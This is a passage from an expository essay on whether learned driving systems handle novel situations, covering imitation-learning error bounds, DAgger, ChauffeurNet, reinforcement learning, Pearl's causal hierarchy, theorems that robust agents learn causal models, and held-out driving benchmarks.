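Here $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the imitator. $J$ is the total penalty over $T$ steps of driving, where each step's penalty is between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the imitator chooses differently from the expert in the situations that the expert gets into.

For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound allows an expected $100^2\times 0.001=10$ extra mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.1. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, $T$, because the imitator can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and that mistake may lead to another on each of up to $T$ remaining steps.

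A car that never recovers from its first mistake comes fairly close to the bound. It has a 9.5 per cent chance of making a mistake in the 100 steps, and on average it spends 4.9 of them in trouble. Doubling the length of the drive raises that average to 18.8 steps, nearly four times as many. At 1,000 steps the bound allows the car to be in trouble for the whole drive, so it no longer guarantees anything. A system that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

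The bound describes the worst case, and many imitators do better because they can correct a small drift. But an engineer cannot tell from $\varepsilon$ alone whether a network can do this. The network that copies the brake light makes only two errors in every 300 recorded pictures, but one of them comes just as the driver begins to brake.

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", that gives the learner practice in the situations it creates:

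1. Record the expert driving and train a first imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the existing data, train a new imitator on everything and repeat.

After enough rounds, at least one of the imitators satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

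The bound now grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than its square. The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest that any single imitator of the chosen type could achieve over the situations collected in $N$ rounds, including those the learners reached by mistake. It may be higher than the $\varepsilon$ of the earlier bound, because recovering from a skid is harder to imitate than keeping to a lane. The $O(1)$ term does not grow with the length of the drive.

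The constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the main term is $0.1u$. If a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, $u$ is 1 and the term is 0.1. If the expert needs five bad steps to recover, $u$ is 5 and the term is 0.5. If nobody can repair the damage, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the term is 10, the same as for plain imitation. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weaker for serious mistakes that are hard to repair, such as pulling out in front of a lorry, than for a slight drift on an empty road.

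In a kart-racing video game with a track floating in space, a learner trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off, no matter how many laps it trained on. The expert's laps were all much alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get free.

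On real roads, the second step of DAgger means letting a system that drives badly get into dangerous situations. De Haan and colleagues point out that a person may not be able to demonstrate the right response in them. Researchers at Waymo looked for a way to create such situations artificially.

### ChauffeurNet

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a planning network on about 26 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network received a map drawn from above by a separate perception system, rather than camera images. The map showed the road, the traffic lights, the intended route and a box for every other road user. From this map and the car's own recent positions, the network planned the next two seconds of driving.

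Bansal and colleagues had already guarded against some shortcuts. They removed long periods in which the car was stopped, and they hid the car's past positions in half of the examples. Otherwise, they explain, the network might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and so never stop when the network was driving.

Even with these precautions, a system trained only to imitate past driving drove badly in simulation. When a parked car partly blocked a two-way street, the system hit the parked car in about half of the 20 trials and sometimes got stuck behind it. When the test placed the system's car off-centre and at an angle as it approached a bend, the system did not recover in any of 20 trials.

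The recordings contained no collisions and few recoveries, so the researchers created examples of both. They took a recorded path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the human driver had ended up. Some of these altered paths ran off the road or through other vehicles. The researchers also added one training penalty that grew with the overlap between the car's predicted position and any other road user, and another that grew with its overlap with anything that was not road. For a random half of the examples, they switched off the imitation terms and trained the network only on the other penalties.

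The full version recovered from every displaced start and hit the parked car in only 10 per cent of trials, some of which began too fast for any driver to avoid it. But behind a slow car, it twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road, and a version that simply gave imitation less weight did better there. Bansal and colleagues also ran the full version on a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs. They listed remaining failures, including getting stuck while edging past obstacles and driving too aggressively in "novel and rare situations".

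They then compared the pure imitator and the full version in two kinds of test. Open-loop testing compares a planned path with the one the human driver took, without carrying out the plan. Closed-loop testing lets the system drive, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. On 10,000 recorded examples, the pure imitator's plans were closer to the human path, but the full version drove far better in closed-loop tests.

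ChauffeurNet is good evidence against the strong claim that learned systems cannot handle anything outside their recordings, because the network learned to avoid collisions that no human driver had demonstrated. But engineers supplied much of what it needed. They knew that the boxes representing the car and other objects should not overlap, and that a displaced car should return to its lane. They built examples and penalties to teach the network both, and this worked for the kinds of trouble they had anticipated.

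### Adding rewards to imitation

A later Waymo project let the system find out for itself which actions lead to trouble. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco and trained a driver to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The left-hand term is reinforcement learning. The driver $\pi$ acts in simulation and collects a reward $R$ for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. This simple reward penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or getting too close to the road edge. The right-hand term is imitation, which favours actions that human drivers took in the recordings $\mathcal{D}$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both terms guide the driver in situations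 that resemble the recordings, but in other situations the guidance comes mainly from the reward. Imitation is included so that the engineers don't have to write a formula for good driving.

Lu and colleagues sorted recorded scenes by difficulty, using a model that predicted whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss. They compared four ways of training on the hardest tenth of the scenes. Closed-loop imitation, the second row below, lets the imitator drive in simulation and trains it to stay close to human driving, with no reward for safety. A failure is a ten-second run in which the car hits something or leaves the road.

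| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's main result, a reduction in failures of over 38 per cent, comes from comparing the combined method with closed-loop imitation on the hardest scenes. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation had slightly fewer failures, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. The combined method also drove shorter distances, and a car that travels less far in ten seconds has fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues showed that a small reward for progress recovers much of the lost distance without making the car notably less safe.

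The simulator also affected the results, because other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. If the car slowed down where the human driver had not, a following car could drive into it. The researchers sorted a sample of failures by hand and attributed 15 of the combined driver's 40 and 6 of the closed-loop imitator's 40 to this kind of mismatch. Some of the combined driver's collisions might therefore not have happened with drivers who could react. Self-play, in which many simulated cars learn by driving among one another, is one way to provide such drivers.

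The table supports compounding error as an explanation. Just letting the imitator drive during training cut failures on the hardest scenes from 5.79 to 4.21 per cent. The table is weaker evidence about novel situations, because the hardest scenes came from the same fleet in the same city, and difficulty was only a proxy for rarity.

### What recordings alone cannot identify

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl explains in general terms what the brake-light network lacks. He sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

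Association concerns which things occur together, and is typically written $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of $y$ when someone observes $x$. In the invented recordings above, when the light is on, the probability that the driver is braking is 29 in 30, or about 97 per cent.

Intervention concerns what happens if someone changes something. Pearl writes $P(y\mid do(x))$ for the probability of $y$ when someone forces $x$ to take a value. If a mechanic rewired the dashboard so that the light came on at random, a driver who ignores the light would still brake a tenth of the time, so $P(\text{braking}\mid do(\text{light on}))$ is 10 per cent. Parking a truck in front of an officer on a test track, to see whether the car still obeys the officer, is also an intervention.

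A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. After a car hits a pedestrian, an investigator may want to know whether the pedestrian would have escaped if the car had braked a second earlier. The answer depends on what that pedestrian would have done in that case, which nobody observed. Lu and colleagues' simulator worked as if everyone would have moved exactly as before.

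Pearl argues that we cannot answer questions at one level of the causal hierarchy using only information from a lower one. Passive observation therefore does not reveal the effects of interventions, "regardless of how big the data". He places deep learning at the level of association because it fits a function to recorded data, which remains association whatever quantity the training optimises. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) keeps this classification for supervised learning, the method used in plain imitation.

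The limit applies to recordings on their own. Pearl's own work shows how to calculate the effects of some interventions from recordings plus assumptions about what causes what. If the only thing that influences both $x$ and $y$ is some recorded factor $z$, then

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

An engineer who knows that hazards make drivers brake can compare moments when the hazard is the same but the light is on in some and off in others. Even the invented recordings allow this, because in the first picture of each braking stretch there is a hazard and the driver is braking, but the light is still off. These pictures are so rare that they hardly affect the training score, so causal confusion can arise even when the data contain evidence against the wrong rule. Giving such pictures more weight may help. If the recordings contain no such evidence, as when an officer is in view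 every time, the engineer needs an assumption or an experiment to tell which rule is right.

Many driving systems don't learn from recordings alone, which gives defenders of learned driving a good reply to Pearl's classification. In closed-loop training, a car brakes or fails to brake, and its training then reflects the consequences. Lu and colleagues say that this lets it establish causal relationships between what it observes, what it does and what follows. A network that waited for the brake light would keep crashing in simulation, and the penalties would push it towards another rule. Pearl accepts the principle, saying that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with their surroundings and that planning systems learn them by trying out their actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* likewise puts bandits, simple learners that try actions and observe the rewards, at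 the level of intervention.

A car trained in closed loop learns from its own interventions, so a learned driver need not be limited to association. But it learns only from the interventions it has tried, in the simulator where it tried them. If the simulated pedestrians never react to the car, it learns that its actions have no effect on pedestrians. Pearl's objection in 2018 was about interventions a machine had not encountered before. He holds that a machine needs a causal model of its environment to cope when that environment changes, and theorists have since developed this claim into a theorem.

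### Do current planners still have these faults?

Most of these experiments date from 2010 to 2022 and used much smaller imitation models than those now on the road. Waymo trains its current system partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, so the failures of pure imitation do not apply directly to it. Tesla describes the network at the core of its supervised product as an imitator, but the network may also have had other training.

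Researchers still treat both faults as unsolved. *GABRIL* (2025) proposes using gaze data to reduce causal confusion in imitators. In *CoIRL-AD* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues write that most end-to-end planners still rely on imitation, accumulate small errors once they control a car, and often generalise poorly to rare situations. They trained two planners side by side, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, and compared them at intervals. If one was clearly ahead, they moved the weaker planner's settings towards the stronger one's or replaced them. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, the resulting planner beat a strong imitation-based planner, with the largest gains on rare situations and on a city outside the training data.

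Zheng and colleagues had the reinforcement learner practise inside a world model instead of an external simulator. The world model was a network that had learned from the recordings to predict how a scene would develop after a given action. Nearly all the recorded actions were those of good drivers, so the recordings contained little evidence of what follows a bad one. Zheng and colleagues warn that the model's predictions for unfamiliar actions can be biased and can make poor choices look good. Pearl's limit therefore still applies, because practising inside a model learned from recordings is not the same as acting in the world.

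Their measurements can't show how much today's planners drift. They used an open-loop test, scoring each planned path by its distance from the human driver's path and by whether it would have hit anything in the recording. Giving the planner two or three past observations as well as the current one brought its paths much closer to the human driver's. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, information about the past also improved the match with the expert, but the car drove worse. It would take a closed-loop test to find out whether this planner also drives worse with past observations.

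## Does driving in novel situations need an understanding that correlation cannot give?

Pearl objected that recordings alone do not reveal what causes what. Other critics go further and hold that people handle strange situations by understanding them, and that training on data does not produce understanding. Some of these critics mean common sense by "understanding", while others mean the ability to think of explanations, or ethical judgment, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

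### Common sense and uncertainty

Marcus begins with edge cases, the unusual circumstances that often confuse learning systems. He argues that nobody can list every odd thing that might happen on a road, so a system that depends on examples will always lack some it needs. People handle such cases by reasoning about what an unfamiliar object might be and how it got there. In his example, someone who has seen few parades notices the crowd at one and decides to stop and wait, while a car may be confused because a mass of people does not match its records of individual pedestrians. When he reprinted this argument in 2023, he conceded that rain and snow had become less of a problem, but he still thought that safety in a driverless car depended too much on "the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning".

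The parade is a fairly weak example of the need for common sense, because a cautious car could respond correctly without knowing what a parade is, by stopping and waiting for any obstruction it failed to classify. Common sense would matter more if waiting were a mistake, for example if the car had stopped where a fire engine needed to pass.

Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that driving systems and language models both guess from statistical patterns, and that neither accounts for unobserved factors as a person would. She writes that they lack "judgment in the face of uncertainty". Her main example is a June 2022 crash involving a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi began a feasible left turn between two cars. Halfway through, it predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The taxi stopped in the middle of the junction, and the Prius hit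 it, injuring people in both cars.

This crash supports Cummings' view that a system can respond badly when it is unsure. It is poor evidence about novel situations, since cars meet oncoming traffic at left turns every day. The taxi's prediction was also physically impossible, and engineers can correct that kind of error with a better motion model or a hand-written limit, so the crash doesn't show that prediction was the wrong tool.

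### Explanations and theories

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that intelligence depends on abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for forming a guess that would explain a surprising observation. Suppose a driver sees three cars ahead swerve around a patch of road that looks empty. The driver may guess that there is broken glass, too small to see from a distance, because that would explain the swerving. Larson argues that deduction cannot supply such a guess, since it only draws out what its premises already contain, and that induction cannot either, since it generalises from what people have observed. He concludes that machines will not reach general intelligence without abduction, and that nobody knows how to program it. An essay in Glass Bead also uses Hume's problem of induction to argue against the idea that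 intelligence is nothing more than inductive prediction.

A car that had learned to follow the path of the vehicles in front could handle the swerving without guessing anything about glass. That habit would mislead it if the three cars were turning into a car park. Larson is right that the driver has to choose between explanations here. But even if he is also right that nobody knows how to program abduction, a trained network might still learn to do it, because engineers don't write out what a network learns.

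Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that prediction from data looks backward, while human theorising looks forward. They reject the view that a rational person holds each belief as strongly as the data support it. They point out that by this standard nobody in 1900 should have believed in powered flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte had observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and inferred that a flying machine was impossible. Experimenters had failed for centuries, and some had died. The Wright brothers believed in powered flight even though the evidence seemed to contradict it. They worked out that they had to solve lift, propulsion and steering, and used this to choose their experiments. Felin and Holweg conclude that new knowledge requires beliefs that go beyond the data, and that systems trained to match their data cannot form such beliefs.

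They admit that they picked the example because the unlikely belief turned out to be true. They also say that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe. Their argument is about language models and scientific discovery. It applies only partly to driving, because a car that acts against its evidence may hurt someone within seconds, while an inventor can spend years testing an improbable idea.

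Felin and Holweg stress that people intervene in the world to get data they lack, and this part of their argument does apply to driving. A driver may edge forward to see past a parked truck, for example. A system trained only to copy recordings isn't rewarded for seeking missing data. A system trained in simulation could learn to seek it if doing so led to higher rewards. That system would also be forward-looking in the ordinary sense of comparing the likely results of different actions, although it would predict those results from past regularities.

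### Reckoning and judgment

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith separates two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgment. Reckoning, in which he includes deep learning, is the calculation that computers excel at. His faculty at the University of Toronto summarises his account of judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thinks more computing power would not close the gap between the two, because the obstacle is how algorithms engage with the world.

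A reviewer in Information Research connected the distinction with six deaths in self-driving car crashes, five of them involving Teslas. Those deaths are weak support for Smith, as the reviewer partly recognised by blaming some of them on reckless drivers. People have judgment in Smith's sense and still cause fatal crashes. To support his view, crash evidence would have to include a case in which the car calculated well, predicted correctly and still did something a responsible person would not have done.

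### The shared argument

These critics disagree about what machines lack, but most of what they say about novel situations fits one argument:

1. Roads will keep producing situations that neither the training data nor the designers covered.
2. In some of those situations, the right action depends on causes or on people's intentions, and similarity to past scenes suggests the wrong action.
3. A system trained on data learns only which things tend to occur together.
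4. Human drivers understand causes and intentions well enough to act correctly in those situations.

It follows that a trained car will fail in some novel situations that a human driver would handle. This is weaker than the claim that learned systems cannot project at all, and it does not establish how often such situations arise.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner rejects premise 3, that training yields only correlations. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), he defends deep learning with ideas from empiricists such as John Locke and Hume, who held that the mind builds abstract ideas out of experience. He argues that networks with many layers do something similar. Each layer transforms what it receives, so that later layers can recognize a chair despite differences in angle, size and lighting. Such a network has therefore learned something more general than associations between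 pixels. Buckner's empiricism also allows for built-in faculties such as memory, attention and imagination, provided they are general-purpose and contain no ready-made knowledge of particular subjects.

A network with memory could, for example, keep obeying a police officer who is hidden by a truck. Buckner therefore has a good answer to anyone who thinks learned systems are inherently limited to surface patterns, but it does not show that a given network has formed the right abstraction. If the officer was visible in every recording, Goodman's riddle applies to abstract features as well as to pixels.

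Another reply is to question premise 4, that human drivers succeed through understanding. Much human driving is trained habit. An experienced driver keeps to the lane and adjusts the gap to the car in front while holding a conversation, and may remember little of the trip afterwards. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that people also handle some new tasks by quick rules of thumb or by similarity to old ones. Buckner warns in general terms against comparing machines with an idealised picture of human thought.

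The critics can accept all this, because their claim is about the moments when habit is not enough and the driver stops talking and starts to think. But thinking takes time. If a wheel comes off a lorry and bounces across the motorway, a driver has a second or two and will probably act on reflex. Understanding helps most in slower situations, such as the hidden officer or a street full of marchers, where a driver has time to work out what is going on. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for situations where the car also has time to stop or ask for help.

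Another reply is that a system cannot predict well enough without modelling causes, so training for prediction will eventually produce causal knowledge. There is some evidence for this in work by Li and colleagues, cited in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), on a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training distribution.

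However, the reply is not true in general, as the network that copied the dashboard brake light showed. The reply holds only if success is judged by a stricter standard than good prediction on familiar data.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt found such a standard. They asked whether a system has to learn causes to cope with change, or whether another inductive bias could be enough. In their setting, the environment consists of variables, some of which cause others. An agent observes some of the variables and chooses an action, and a known formula gives the value $U$ of the outcome. A shift is an outside change to the environment, such as fixing a variable at one value or moving an object. The agent is told what the shift is and has to choose a policy, or rule for acting, without retraining. Its regret is the expected value it loses compared with the best policy.

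The theorem concerns agents whose regret is at most $\delta$ after every shift $\sigma$ in a large set $\Sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta\qquad\text{for all }\sigma\in\Sigma$$

Here $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy after the shift and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best one. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knows $U$ and these policies can reconstruct a causal model of everything in the environment that influences $U$. If the agent has no regret, the model is exact. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that an agent with a nearly correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

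Here is an example with invented numbers. A car is about to pass a stopped bus. It should slow down if a passenger is about to step out in front of it, and keep its speed otherwise. A passenger steps out 80 per cent of the time when the bus doors are open and 10 per cent of the time when they are shut. A sign on the bus lights up whenever the doors open, so in ordinary traffic the sign predicts whether a passenger will step out exactly as well as the doors do. Then the sign's bulb fails while the doors are open. A car that relies on the sign keeps its speed, which is right 20 per cent of the time, while slowing down would be right 80 per cent of the time. If a correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the car's regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

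Suppose an investigator does not know the 80 per cent figure and tries to reconstruct it from the choices of a car with no regret. The investigator describes a mixed shift to the car, in which the doors are forced open with probability $q$ and passengers are otherwise prevented from stepping out. The chance that a passenger steps out is then $0.8q$. As the investigator raises $q$, the car switches from keeping its speed to slowing down when this chance passes one half, at $q=0.625$. The investigator can then divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover 0.8. A similar test with the doors forced shut gives 0.1. Changing the sign while holding the doors fixed makes no difference, so the investigator can infer from the car's choices that the doors matter and the sign does not.

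The theorem has several conditions:

- The set $\Sigma$ must contain all mixtures of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which change a variable's value without reference to the other variables.
- The best policy must depend on the environment. If one policy were best everywhere, an agent could use it without knowing any causes.
- The agent's action must not influence the environmental variables that affect the outcome.
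- The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones in which a variable has effects but never changes the average outcome.

### Why the theorem helps both sides

Critics can use the theorem to defend premise 2, that similarity to past scenes is not always enough, because it implies that no car can cope with the whole range of shifts unless its behaviour reflects the causal structure of its surroundings. Defenders can use it against premise 3. The theorem applies to any agent, whatever its design and training, so a learned driver that was robust enough would have acquired causal knowledge through learning. Richens and Everitt add that training across many environments rewards an agent for acquiring such knowledge.

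They also say that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not identify that model, as could happen if the doors and the sign agreed in every recording. Learning can therefore supply the structure that critics say is missing, but only if the data and built-in assumptions are enough to determine it.

The theorem does not show that any existing car has a causal model of traffic. Richens and Everitt illustrated the result on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. The theorem implies that a car without an accurate causal model will do badly after at least one shift in $\Sigma$, but that shift may never occur on a real road, so the car does not necessarily fail there. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts needs less causal knowledge.

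Another limitation is that the agent receives a description of each shift. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls this unnatural because real agents have to detect changes through their own senses. Richens and Everitt answer that coping with an unannounced shift is harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge. On that answer the theorem still holds, but a car could have all the required causal knowledge and still fail because it did not notice the failed bulb.

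### Agents that affect their surroundings

The condition on the agent's influence is a serious restriction for driving. A pedestrian may step out because the car has slowed down, and other drivers react to the car too. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) uses a self-driving car as an example, since its route affects which lanes are free and how others drive. The paper describes a procedure that recovers the causal model even when the agent's actions affect the outcome through the environment. The procedure requires an agent that acts perfectly after every shift, and some prior knowledge of the causal structure around the agent's decision. A fuller paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), applies the results to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of its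 surroundings. This is much closer to driving, where the car makes many decisions a minute and never sees everything.

Richens and colleagues proved a related theorem about pursuing many goals in one environment that does not change. Suppose an agent can achieve any sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, with a chance of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

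$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that handles 101 subgoals with $\delta=0.1$, the bound on the error for an event with a 50 per cent chance is about 7.5 percentage points. For a one-in-a-million event it is about 0.00015, which is 150 times the event's true probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and stay within the bound. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent may not need to learn rare transitions. Their theorem is good support for the claim that competence requires a model of common events, but very weak support for the claim that it requires a model of rare ones.

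They also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can perform perfectly without having learned any model. They note that an agent may be able to reach every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. The car that passes the bus could do well for years without knowing whether the doors or the sign mattered, as long as no bulb failed.

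Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed the requirements so that the agent has to perform well only on average over a set of test tasks and may choose its actions partly at random. If the agent can see the whole environment, its choices again yield an approximate model of what its actions do. If it sees only part, Nayebi shows that to succeed it must remember enough to tell apart histories with clearly different futures. At the junction with the hidden officer, a car therefore has to remember the signal if the test tasks include cases that depend on it. But Nayebi writes that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish "internal states that are never tested by the ...".

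### Can anyone test a car for understanding?

If understanding means knowledge of causes, researchers can test for it by changing causes separately from the things that usually accompany them. For example, they could darken the sign while the doors stay open. A car with the right causal knowledge should change its behaviour when a cause changes and ignore changes in things that merely accompany it. Many successes would be better evidence than one, particularly if people outside the company chose the changes.

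If a car passed every such test, then by the theorem its behaviour would contain as much information as a causal model. A critic could still object that the car does not use such a model internally. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* notes that the theorem is about what an agent does, not how it is built. Someone else can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but the proof does not show that the agent uses one. Researchers can investigate whether it does by altering the network's internal representations, as Li and colleagues did with Othello. The answer could matter in practice, because two networks that behave alike in all the tests may behave differently in a situation the tests did not cover.

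Some kinds of understanding would not show up in driving even if the tests were complete. Nayebi proves that perfect knowledge of what actions do is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose that half of all pedestrians step back when a car sounds its horn, and half step back when it doesn't. The horn may have no effect on anyone, or it may make everyone who would have stayed step back and everyone who would have stepped back stay. The car has the same reason to sound its horn or not in both cases, so it can choose well without knowing which is true. A person assigning blame after a crash may need to know, because a pedestrian who stepped back after the horn would have done so without it in the first case but not in the second.

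Smith's notion of judgment can similarly be divided into what affects driving and what doesn't. If ethical commitment changes what a driver does, such as leading them to break a minor traffic rule to let an ambulance through, researchers can test whether a car does the same. If a car could behave exactly as a responsible person would in every situation and still lack judgment, that lack would matter to whether anyone should hold the car responsible, but not to whether it can handle a novel situation.

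However, no one can run every test, so the practical dispute remains. People who say a car has learned only very good correlations predict that it will fail after some change nobody has tried, while people who credit it with causal knowledge predict that it will not. They can settle any particular case by trying the change, if one of them thinks of it before the car meets it on the road.

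## How well do learned drivers handle cases kept out of their training, and does more data help?

Researchers can measure projection by keeping one kind of situation out of a system's training data and then testing the system on it. In such a held-out test, they might remove every recording with an animal in the road, train on the rest, and then test on scenes with animals. Engineers usually set aside a random sample of their recordings for testing instead, so the test contains the same kinds of scene as the training data, in roughly the same proportions.

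Several things can spoil a test on withheld scenes. Footage of the same event may stay in the training data under another label. The withheld scenes may be harder than the rest, so even a system trained on them would do worse. The score may also measure something other than driving, which was a common problem in research on planning.

### Matching a recording and driving a car

*NuPlan* (2021) introduced a public benchmark for planning software, with one open-loop test and two closed-loop tests. In the non-reactive closed-loop test, other road users repeat their recorded movements while the planner drives. In the reactive version, a simple model controls the other vehicles so they can respond to the planner.

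As with ChauffeurNet, the planners that scored best in open loop did not drive best. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that learned planners did best on the benchmark in open loop, while a hand-written rule called IDM scored highest in closed loop. IDM sets the car's speed mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The learned planners got into situations that were not in their training data, and neither altering the training examples nor training in closed loop fully solved the problem. However, the simulated traffic followed a rule similar to IDM, which may have given IDM an unfair advantage.

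Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that doing well in open loop partly requires driving worse in closed loop. Their hybrid of a rule-based planner and a learned forecaster got better open-loop scores than the rule-based planner while carrying out identical manoeuvres. This is possible because a plan covers several seconds, but the car follows only the beginning before it plans again. A learned correction to the rest of the plan can bring it closer to the human's path without changing how the car drives. They advise against using open-loop scores as the main measure of planning, although all their experiments used one simulator.

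Open-loop scores are especially misleading for unusual events, because there is often more than one good response. Suppose a scooter falls off a lorry and the human driver steers round it to the left. A planner that brakes in its lane might finish 15 metres from the human's position and be safe. Another planner might copy the swerve but pass one metre too far to the right and hit the scooter, yet it would score better because it stayed closer to the human's position. On ordinary roads, a good score can be too easy to get. Earlier studies of the nuScenes recordings found that a planner could score well by extending the car's recent motion, without using the camera images.

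### Driving routes with one thing changed

Closed-loop tests can also overstate how well a system handles novelty, because many of them reuse scenarios from training. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to avoid this, with 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other contains a version that existing training sets lack. The two routes share the same road, starting points, traffic and destination, according to *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that uses the benchmark. A difference in performance should therefore come from the changed scenario and not from a harder road.

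There are 17 new kinds of scenario. Some change only the scene's appearance, in ways that a good driver should ignore. Others put unfamiliar obstacles in the car's way or arrange obstacles differently, so the car has to steer round them. Others give the car a new reason to brake, such as an animal crossing the road. The last group calls for unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping because the whole road is blocked. A second program, which has complete information about the simulated world, checks that each scenario has a solution.

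Several leading driving models did consistently worse on the changed routes, with success rates falling by an average of 22.8 per cent. *BLUE* describes the benchmark's comparisons as relative changes. On that reading, a model that completed 80 of 100 familiar routes would complete about 62 of 100 changed ones.

The models still completed most of the routes they would otherwise have completed, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that systems that learn correlations cannot project at all. But the drop is large for changes that would give most human drivers little trouble. A person who has never seen a particular animal on a road still knows to brake for it. The result comes from research models in a simulator, so we can't infer from it how often the cars now carrying passengers would fail.

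### New combinations of familiar traffic

A learned driver may have seen a broken-down bus, passengers in the road and a cyclist on the wrong side in training, but never all three together. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) measured how much such new combinations affect forecasts of where other road users will go. Their network took about one second of traffic from a Waymo dataset as input and predicted the next eight seconds.

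Two descriptions covered each road user's situation. The first covered its own movement and place on the road, including speed, lane and distance to stop signs and crossings. The second covered the traffic around it, such as who was crossing its path and how soon they might collide. Software then sorted each kind of description into 11 groups, giving up to 121 pairings. The road user could be any vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the recording, so the pairings do not specifically describe the self-driving car.

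In the closed-world setting, every withheld pairing combined two groups that appeared separately in training but never together. In the open-world setting, at least one of the two groups never appeared in training. The network made six predictions for each road user, and the table gives the error of the best one.

| Setting and measure | Familiar pairings | Withheld pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world, average error over the path | 2.11 m | 2.11 m |
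| Closed-world, error at the end of the path | 4.63 m | 4.99 m |
| Open-world, average error over the path | 1.97 m | 2.12 m |
| Open-world, error at the end of the path | 4.33 m | 5.15 m |

Stoler and colleagues averaged the changes in these two measures and a third, which also penalises the network for low confidence in its best prediction. The average increase in error was 5.0 per cent in the closed-world setting and 14.7 per cent in the open-world one.

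The withheld cases were also harder, because the researchers deliberately chose groups whose movements a simple motion formula predicted badly. By that measure, both test sets were about 20 per cent more difficult than the familiar cases. To limit the effect, the researchers weighted easy and hard cases in fixed proportions when calculating the errors. The difference between the two settings is more informative than either figure alone, because both test sets were harder by about the same amount. The network did much better when its training had included both parts of a new combination. This matches the moderate claim's prediction that learned systems project to cases that resemble old ones in features the systems represent.

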